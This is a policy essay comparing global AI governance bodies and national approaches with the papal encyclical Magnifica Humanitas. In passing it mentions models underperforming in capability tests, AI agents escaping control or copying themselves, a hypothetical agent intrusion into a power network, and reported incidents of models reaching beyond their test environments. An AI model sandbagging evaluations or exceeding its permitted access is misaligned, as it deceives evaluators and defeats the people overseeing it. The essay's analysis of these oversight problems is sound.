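In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its measures include testing models for risks, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. About twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, filed accounts in the first round. The OECD does not audit these accounts, and companies can choose what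 to leave out.

At the G7 meetings that France hosted in 2026, governments focused on protecting children. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists commitments to build safety into AI systems from the start, make them appropriate for the user's age and act together against AI-generated images of child abuse. These commitments are close to what Leo asked of governments in November 2025. Child protection is probably the easiest part of his programme for governments to accept, because they already agree that such images are criminal and no army gains an advantage from them.

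### The AI summits

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The hosts of later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi set their own agendas, which focused less on safety and more on investment and development.

Sixteen companies made the most specific promise at Seoul in May 2024. Each would set its own limits on acceptable risk, publish them before the Paris summit in February 2025, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks within those limits. Four more companies joined later. About a dozen of the twenty had published something by the summit, and the others faced no penalty.

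About sixty countries signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had both attended the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, refused to sign even though the declaration had no legal force.

The summits' most useful product is arguably the *International AI Safety Report*, in which independent experts review research. The UN, the OECD, the EU and the 30 countries invited to Bletchley can each nominate someone to advise its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Panel. The two reports overlap a good deal, but many more countries have a part in choosing the experts for the UN's.

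### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing frontier models in November 2023. A year later, in San Francisco, they launched a network of such bodies with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. China is not a member. The members have since replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

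The network has no treaty and little or no common budget, and funding for its institutes varies greatly. Britain committed £100 million to the team that became its institute, while Congress gave the American one up to $10 million for its first year. The institutes have run tests together, including one in 2025 on whether AI agents leak private data or help with fraud when users write in different languages.

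Engineers at these institutes test AI models, sometimes before release, which the UN's Panel cannot do. But the British and American institutes test by agreement with the developers, who can refuse or limit access. Only the EU's AI Office, a member of the network, can demand information from companies under EU law and fine them.

### What no body does

The table shows which of the four functions of oversight each arrangement performs.

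| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force | Rules | Knowledge | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 40 experts | None | No | Yes | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | None | No | Exchange of experience | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories in June 2026 | Treaty, not in force in June 2026 | Yes | Reports by governments | Left to each party | Left to each party |
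| OECD principles | 47 governments | Voluntary | Yes | Studies and records of incidents | No | No |
| G7 code | Companies that choose to report | Voluntary | Yes | Companies' own accounts | No | No |
| Testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None as a network | Common test methods | Yes | Usually only if the developer agrees | No |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Voluntary | Pledges | Yes, through the safety report | No | No |

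No body in the table can enforce anything against a company or government, and their ability to verify compliance is only slightly greater. An institute may find that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but governments can't tell from that finding whether the developer has kept a promise. To check a promise, someone would also need to know what the company had trained, how it had tested the model and who had access. The EU can ask for this information within its own market, but no one can ask for it worldwide.

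The Panel reached a similar judgment about the forums where governments and developers talk, describing the summits, the OECD partnership and the network of institutes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The description is accurate, since the next host can change a summit's subject and most countries have no seat in the network. The Panel suggested a permanent UN platform as one promising option, though as a UN body it has an obvious interest in recommending the UN.

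### Judging the bodies by the encyclical

*Magnifica Humanitas* contains at least four demands that can serve as criteria for an institution. People affected by AI should take part in decisions about it (paragraphs 13 and 107), oversight should be independent of AI companies (106), no country should keep AI's benefits for itself (73), and somebody identifiable should answer for harm (105).

The Global Dialogue does best on participation, because it is open to every state and to campaigners, but speaking time is very short. If 163 delegations each spoke for three minutes during two six-hour days, less than four hours would remain for 1,000 other organisations, or about 14 seconds each. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a separate full-day meeting that 180 campaigners, policymakers and practitioners held in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue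 ended.

The other bodies do worse on participation. A data labeller in Nairobi has no way to take part in the G7, and summit hosts choose whom to invite. While drafting the Council of Europe's convention, governments moved the detailed negotiations into a group that campaigners could not attend. But the encyclical does not settle how much participation is enough. An authoritarian government can send a delegation that its citizens did not choose, and Leo does not explain whether that counts as participation.

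The Panel's weak point is its independence. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, five of the 40 members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not exclude those who have them. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed companies it assesses.

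The Panel's brief on the breach at Hugging Face is some evidence against the suspicion that the Panel protects the industry. In it, the Panel blamed both poor security and the way developers train their agents, though this does not prove that it will be as frank about every company. Leo's criterion is too general to decide whether company scientists should sit on the Panel. Without them the Panel would know less about frontier models, and a sensible rule might let them advise but not draft findings about their employers. His criterion would clearly exclude them from a body that inspected companies.

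The UN bodies give poorer countries recognition but hardly any resources. The Panel has members from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Ethiopia, and both it and the Dialogue have described the shortage of computing power in detail, but neither can pay for chips. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network. Leo's principle of solidarity calls for rich countries to share resources as well as acknowledge the gap.

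It does not specify which rules would help poorer countries, though. A government could cite the interests of the poor to keep model weights open, since the Panel found that open weights let local developers adapt AI for farming and medical imaging. It could also cite the same interests to restrict weights because of the risk of misuse.

The Council of Europe's convention is the strongest on accountability, at least for public authorities, because it requires information, a way to complain and independent oversight. It still falls short of paragraph 105 if a government leaves companies to a voluntary code. The OECD, the G7 and the summits ask companies to be accountable but give an injured person no remedy. The Panel and the Dialogue don't decide individual cases, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether they provide a remedy.

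### Appeals for binding limits

Many scientists and campaigners consider these arrangements inadequate and want governments to ban certain kinds of AI. They published three appeals in autumn 2025.

The first came from the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which a Vatican foundation held in Rome on 12 and 13 September. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They asked governments to ban the development of superintelligence until the public consents and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. They also wanted to keep AI from making life-and-death decisions, deny it legal personhood, prevent monopolies and end the race between companies and countries.

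*Magnifica Humanitas* includes similar versions of several of these demands, but the appeal itself is not papal teaching, and Leo has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

On 22 September the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, strongly enforced limits that no AI system or developer may cross. The organisers suggested limits, such as bans on AI that copies itself without permission or controls nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments.

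A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement of about thirty words calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which soon had more than 100,000 signatures. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Their political range suggests that the worry is widespread, although they may not agree on how to enforce a ban or who should do it.

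Critics usually object that red lines for AI are hard to define. For example, ordinary software often starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, so regulators who want to ban AI that copies itself would have to specify whose permission counts and how much freedom the system may have. Legislators can write such rules for some uses. Since February 2025, the EU has banned social scoring and several other practices, with definitions that courts can apply. Banning a capability is harder because someone has to test for it before the model is finished, and the model may perform below its actual ability in tests.

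Ressa and Bengio both signed the call for red lines, and five months later the UN appointed them to its Panel, whose members elected them co-chairs. In that role they can report evidence that agents escape human control, but the General Assembly has forbidden the Panel to recommend a prohibition. The call's deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not agreed on any worldwide red line.

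## What governments propose, and how they have answered the pope

Governments have set no worldwide limits on AI, partly because the most powerful ones want different things. The United States relies on promises from its companies, China is setting up its own international organisation, and the European Union already has a law with fines. Useful points of comparison with the papal call are whether each approach is binding, who takes part, what is checked and whose interests come first.

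### The American rejection of global governance

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

American officials argued that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February 2026, warning that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He instead proposed "real AI sovereignty", which American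 technology would help allies achieve, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Part of this argument resembles subsidiarity, but that principle also calls for help when a state cannot cope alone. Kratsios's position gives a small country no protection from a dangerous model released abroad. This kind of sovereignty also depends on the supplier, since a government that runs its hospitals on American models may lose access to those models.

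Few other countries agreed with Kratsios. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States was alone in pushing back at the UN meetings that week, while most speakers wanted cooperation, especially to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. CSIS also took Kratsios's remarks as a sign of scepticism about voluntary agreements.

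The American government does cooperate with countries it chooses. In 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a group of countries with the most advanced technology companies. The group's aims include reliable supply chains, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Countries that only have users of AI lack the chip factories or rare minerals that would give them something to offer such a group, although their people may have as much at stake.

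In September 2026, under the American presidency of the G20, the main forum of large economies, officials also produced a statement on AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Leo would welcome much of that but would ask who receives the gains.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

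1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as use. This includes the risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

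The signatories gave no dates at first. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

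The Accord covers training, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly does not cover, and in that respect it is closer to Francis's request for rules on AI development. But the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The auditors' independence is also uncertain, because each company chooses and pays its own. Accounting has long had this problem. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that proved badly misleading. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the Accord has no equivalent. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head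 of the American communications regulator, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the Accord "much better than nothing", as Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. That is fair, because an auditor with real access could find a problem that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. But such an audit would meet Leo's request for independent oversight only if somebody other than the company decided what the auditor could see and whether the public could read the findings.

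The federal government also reviews some frontier models itself, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish the confidential framework. Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, but it is harder to justify for the rules, such as which models officials examine and what happens if one fails.

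### A bill to ban superintelligence

Some American legislators want much stricter controls. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

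The bill would create legal duties, which makes it closer than the Accord to what Francis wanted. It goes further than Leo, who has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence. As national legislation, it could not by itself stop a developer in another country. *Reason* objected mainly that the bill's definitions would criminalize some of today's AI. If that is right, the bill would need a narrower test of what counts as a precursor.

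### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Vietnam, Iran, Togo, Sudan and Brunei signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

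By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first country to ratify the agreement (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). The organization was not yet fully operating. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would now promote its "physical operation", focusing on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

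*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an answer to "the call of the Global South". UN Secretary-General Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", a view close to Leo's. WAICO is outside the UN system, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

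The practical offer is modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about seven a year for each of the 134 members of the UN's Group of 77 if the places were divided equally. Seven engineers could still help a small ministry that has none.

WAICO is founded on a treaty, which makes it more formal than the American Accord. But a treaty can found an organisation without limiting anyone's AI, and training courses and shared technology do not require inspectors. The members also agree with Leo less about participation than their speeches suggest. He wants workers, religious communities and other citizens to have a say, while several of the founding governments imprison their critics.

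Chinese developers do face binding rules at home. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. The rules also require AI content to reflect "core socialist values". These are real checks before release, and officials use them partly to protect the Communist Party from criticism. A censor could therefore meet a demand for strict oversight without being independent in any sense that Leo would recognise.

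### What the two rivals have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "SI" or "AI". In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

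If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack, and a quick call through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the caller decides what to disclose. The channel gives neither side a right to inspect anything, and it doesn't include third countries.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU is the only one of the three with general legal powers over frontier developers from several countries. The first article of its AI Act says the law is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to create a single market in which companies can innovate under the same rules.

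The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties on newer models. Through its AI Office it can:

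- demand documents and information from a developer,
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary,
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market,
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. That is large enough for a company to take seriously, but one in close competition with its rivals might still choose to pay it, although losing the European market would do it more harm.

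These powers fit paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas* better than anything in Washington or Beijing, because the people who check the model do not work for the company and have legal authority. But the Act exempts military uses and research, and its rules mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. The AI Office can do much less about an American developer that keeps its strongest model for its own engineers.

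The Act also protects Europeans first. If a company decides it is cheaper to sell one version of its product worldwide, people in Kenya benefit from rules they had no part in making. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. But a Kenyan regulator cannot ask the AI Office to open a case on behalf of Kenyans, and the company can still sell a version with fewer safeguards in Kenya.

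New European product liability rules, which cover software, will give people harmed by faulty AI another remedy from 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued for using liability of this general kind, instead of an approval system, to discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability.

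Liability fits the papal demand that somebody identifiable answer for harm. It works well when a medical program gives one patient the wrong dose, but badly in a catastrophe, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage and no payment can bring back the dead. Where a model could cause harm on that scale, somebody has to check it beforehand.

### Brazil and India

Brazil has tried to avoid committing to a single approach. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate AI according to risk, much as the EU does, and give people rights to an explanation and to human review. In July 2025 it hosted the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies in Rio de Janeiro, where they called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil then became a founding member of WAICO, and its minister for public management, Esther Dweck, attended the signing.

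These choices are less contradictory than they look. Brazil has no leading AI developer, so almost any forum where it has a seat gives it more influence than it would have alone. The bill is also close to what Leo wants for the woman in the earlier example who lost her housing benefit. Under the bill, a Brazilian in her position could ask for reasons without waiting for a treaty.

India has preferred not to pass a general AI law. In guidelines of November 2025 its government argued that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and listed "innovation over restraint" among its principles. The declaration from the summit it hosted in February 2026 emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. India has many engineers and hundreds of millions of poor people, so the harm from missing useful technology is a serious moral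 consideration, and Leo's principle of solidarity does not require India to ignore it. But a farmer who loses a loan because of a faulty model may have only a company's promise to rely on.

| Position | Binding or voluntary | Who takes part | What anyone checks | Whose interests come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papal call | A treaty (Francis), or shared rules in any form (Leo) | Everyone whom AI affects | AI companies, through independent oversight | The common good, with attention to the poor |
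| United States | Voluntary | Six companies and the White House | Companies' controls, through auditors they hire | The American lead in AI |
| China | A treaty to found WAICO, and binding rules at home | WAICO's member governments | Products in China, through state regulators | Developing countries officially, and the Chinese state |
| European Union | Binding | EU institutions, after consulting companies and experts | Models on the European market, through the AI Office | People and companies in the EU |
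| Brazil | A bill that the Senate passed, and support for UN rules | Parliament at home, and governments in several forums | AI that could endanger people's rights, under the bill | Brazilians, and a larger role for developing countries |
| India | Mostly voluntary, on top of existing law | Government and industry | Breaches of existing law | Growth and wide access |

### Reactions to *Magnifica Humanitas*

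Few politicians attacked the encyclical directly when it came out. Vice-President J.D. Vance, a Catholic who has argued with Leo about war and migration, publicly welcomed its publication, as Banchoff wrote in The Tablet. His welcome did not change American policy on global governance. Someone in Vance's position can agree that AI should serve people and still think a UN body would be bad at ensuring that it does.

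Anthropic's Chris Olah gave the warmest response from a company. RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* reports that he wanted "religious communities, civil society, scholars, governments" to follow the pope's example and look closely at AI. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at the Jesuit-run Santa Clara University, called the encyclical "a landmark opportunity" for the world to think about what a new technology is for.

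Many people in Silicon Valley endorse the pope's recommendations, according to an article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations. Endorsing them is easy before anyone has turned them into rules. The article also describes Leo as wanting to shift power to "international treaty bodies with enforcement authority", which is firmer than his own wording. It is better on the politics, describing the United States as the country most capable of building international oversight, the least willing to do so, and one that no group of middle powers could replace.

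In *The morality of AI* (CMS, 2026), lawyers at the firm CMS doubted that the encyclical would have much practical effect, because little action had followed Pope Francis's climate encyclical, *Laudato Si'*. They also noted Leo's comparison with slavery. Leo asked pardon in the name of the Church because popes did not fully condemn slavery until the nineteenth century, and the lawyers read this as a challenge to technology leaders who resist regulation. His admission that the Church has been slow before makes his appeal more credible in one way, but it also gives critics a reason to ask why anyone should rely on the Church's judgment now.

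### Handing the lead to China

The main objection in Washington is that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) summarises an October 2026 interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." His argument also applies to the encyclical, though he was not talking about it. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the world may end up using Chinese models, which he said lack guardrails, and Leo's request would then have made AI less safe.

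Much of what Leo asks for would not slow research. For example, a right of appeal for people who apply for benefits would not hinder the engineers who train frontier models. Even his request to slow down is partly about use. RNS quotes him defending "a slower pace in adopting AI", and a hospital can adopt a diagnostic program slowly while the developer works on the next version as fast as before.

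Testing before release is a harder case, but how much harm it would do depends on the details. If American developers were six months ahead, a rule that made them test each model for three months before selling it would delay their income, but they could keep training in the meantime and so keep most of their technical lead. Rivals, who can partly copy a model by training their own on its answers, would also have to wait longer to do so. A nine-month halt to training, however, could use up the whole lead.

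Supporters of that kind of halt have to reply that both countries should stop together. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026) that the two governments should make safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. An AI agent that escapes an American company's control is dangerous to Americans whichever country is ahead. This is a good reason to negotiate, but each government would still need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

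Trump also shows little sign of wanting such a deal. In late September he said that he did not want an AI safety agreement with China, even though Bessent was discussing rogue agents and biological attacks with the Chinese vice premier. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called that month for the industry to slow its most advanced work, Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Sacks took a similar view, telling CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Both men treat safety as the companies' responsibility. Leo also places responsibility on developers, but he does not think a company under competitive pressure will reliably restrain itself. The three executives' appeal for everyone to slow down suggests that he is right.

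### What *Laudato Si'* did to public opinion

After Francis published *Laudato Si'* in June 2015, researchers studied whether a pope can change policy and reached different conclusions.

Nan Li and colleagues used telephone surveys of 2,755 American adults, more than 700 of them Catholic. About half were interviewed before the encyclical came out and the rest afterwards. People who had heard of it were not more worried about climate change overall. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also tended to find the pope less credible on the subject. The researchers suggested that these Catholics felt a conflict between their party and their Church, and resolved it by trusting the pope less.

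This is evidence of polarisation, but not proof that Francis's encyclical caused it. People who follow the news closely are more likely to have heard of an encyclical and usually already have stronger party loyalties, so the gap might have existed without it.

Edward Maibach and colleagues interviewed about 900 Americans in the spring of 2015 and again that autumn. Concern about global warming had risen, particularly among Catholics. Seventeen per cent of all respondents and 35 per cent of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views, though people are not very good at saying what changed their minds. Interviewing the same people twice is an advantage, but the study had no comparison group that had not heard the pope's message. Francis had also visited the United States in September, just before the second round, so the researchers may have measured opinion at its peak.

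An experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They surveyed about 1,200 Americans on climate change, first showing some of them a picture of Francis. Those who saw it were more likely to consider climate change a moral issue, and the effect was noticeable among Republicans. Because the researchers chose at random who saw the picture, it probably caused the difference. But they measured answers given a few minutes later, which may be a poor guide to how someone votes the following year.

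The 2015 encyclical did not close the political gap among Catholics on climate change. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 82 per cent of Catholic Democrats called it an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 25 per cent of Catholic Republicans.

One reason may be that many Catholics heard little about it from their bishops. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan publications between 2014 and 2019, and found that only 93, or 0.8 per cent, mentioned climate change. The columns are an incomplete measure, because bishops can also teach in other ways, such as giving sermons or putting solar panels on schools. Still, they suggest that an encyclical's message does not reach parishioners automatically.

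### From opinion to law

Francis deliberately published *Laudato Si'* before the Paris climate talks, which opened five months later. He said that the French environment minister, Ségolène Royal, had urged him to finish it before the talks, so the host government evidently thought it would help. Many leaders quoted or praised the pope in Paris, and negotiators adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015.

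It is much harder to show that Francis changed the result. The United States and China had announced their climate targets together in November 2014, seven months before the encyclical, which removed one of the largest obstacles to a deal. Most governments had submitted pledges by October 2015. Small island states had campaigned for years for a 1.5°C limit on warming. Francis may have made it easier for some leaders to compromise, but none of the main terms clearly depends on him.

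Even if Pope Francis changed many Americans' attitudes in the autumn of 2015, he did not change enough votes in Congress. On 24 September he asked Congress in person to act on the environment. On 17 November the Senate voted 52 to 46 to block President Obama's limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, and the House of Representatives did the same on 1 December, the second day of the Paris talks. Obama vetoed the measure. American negotiators had to keep the emission targets in the Paris Agreement legally non-binding, largely because the Senate would not have approved binding ones.

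The Church has had more success where it was strong locally and asked for one definite thing. In March 2017 El Salvador became the first country to ban all metal mining, by a vote of 69 in the 84-seat legislature. The archbishop of San Salvador had led a march to the legislature to deliver a draft law from the country's Jesuit university, and campaigners had cited *Laudato Si'* in their arguments. Polluted rivers and a long dispute with a foreign mining company also contributed to the ban. The Church could not keep the ban in force, and the legislature repealed it in December 2024 under a different government.

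Popes have also affected relations between states when both sides wanted their help. Argentina and Chile nearly went to war in 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel. Both countries were largely Catholic and accepted John Paul II's mediation, which led to a treaty in 1984. The United States and China have not asked Leo to mediate over AI. His ties with Beijing are particularly weak, since the Holy See has long had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead.

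The main AI policies of 2026 do not show much papal influence either. China proposed WAICO ten months before the encyclical, and the EU passed its AI Act two years before it. The White House Accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and its wording on unauthorised access closely matches those incidents. Leo may have influenced some of the people involved, but other causes are enough to explain what they did.

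Americans are not yet as neatly divided by party over AI as they are over climate change, so the politics of AI could still turn out differently. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same appeal against superintelligence, but it is hard to imagine them both supporting a carbon tax. The study by Li and colleagues suggests that this could change if people came to see AI rules as the pope's side in a quarrel with Trump. A bishop in Ohio or Texas could instead ask his own senators for a specific law, such as a right to human review of benefit decisions, which might carry less of that risk than another general appeal from Rome.
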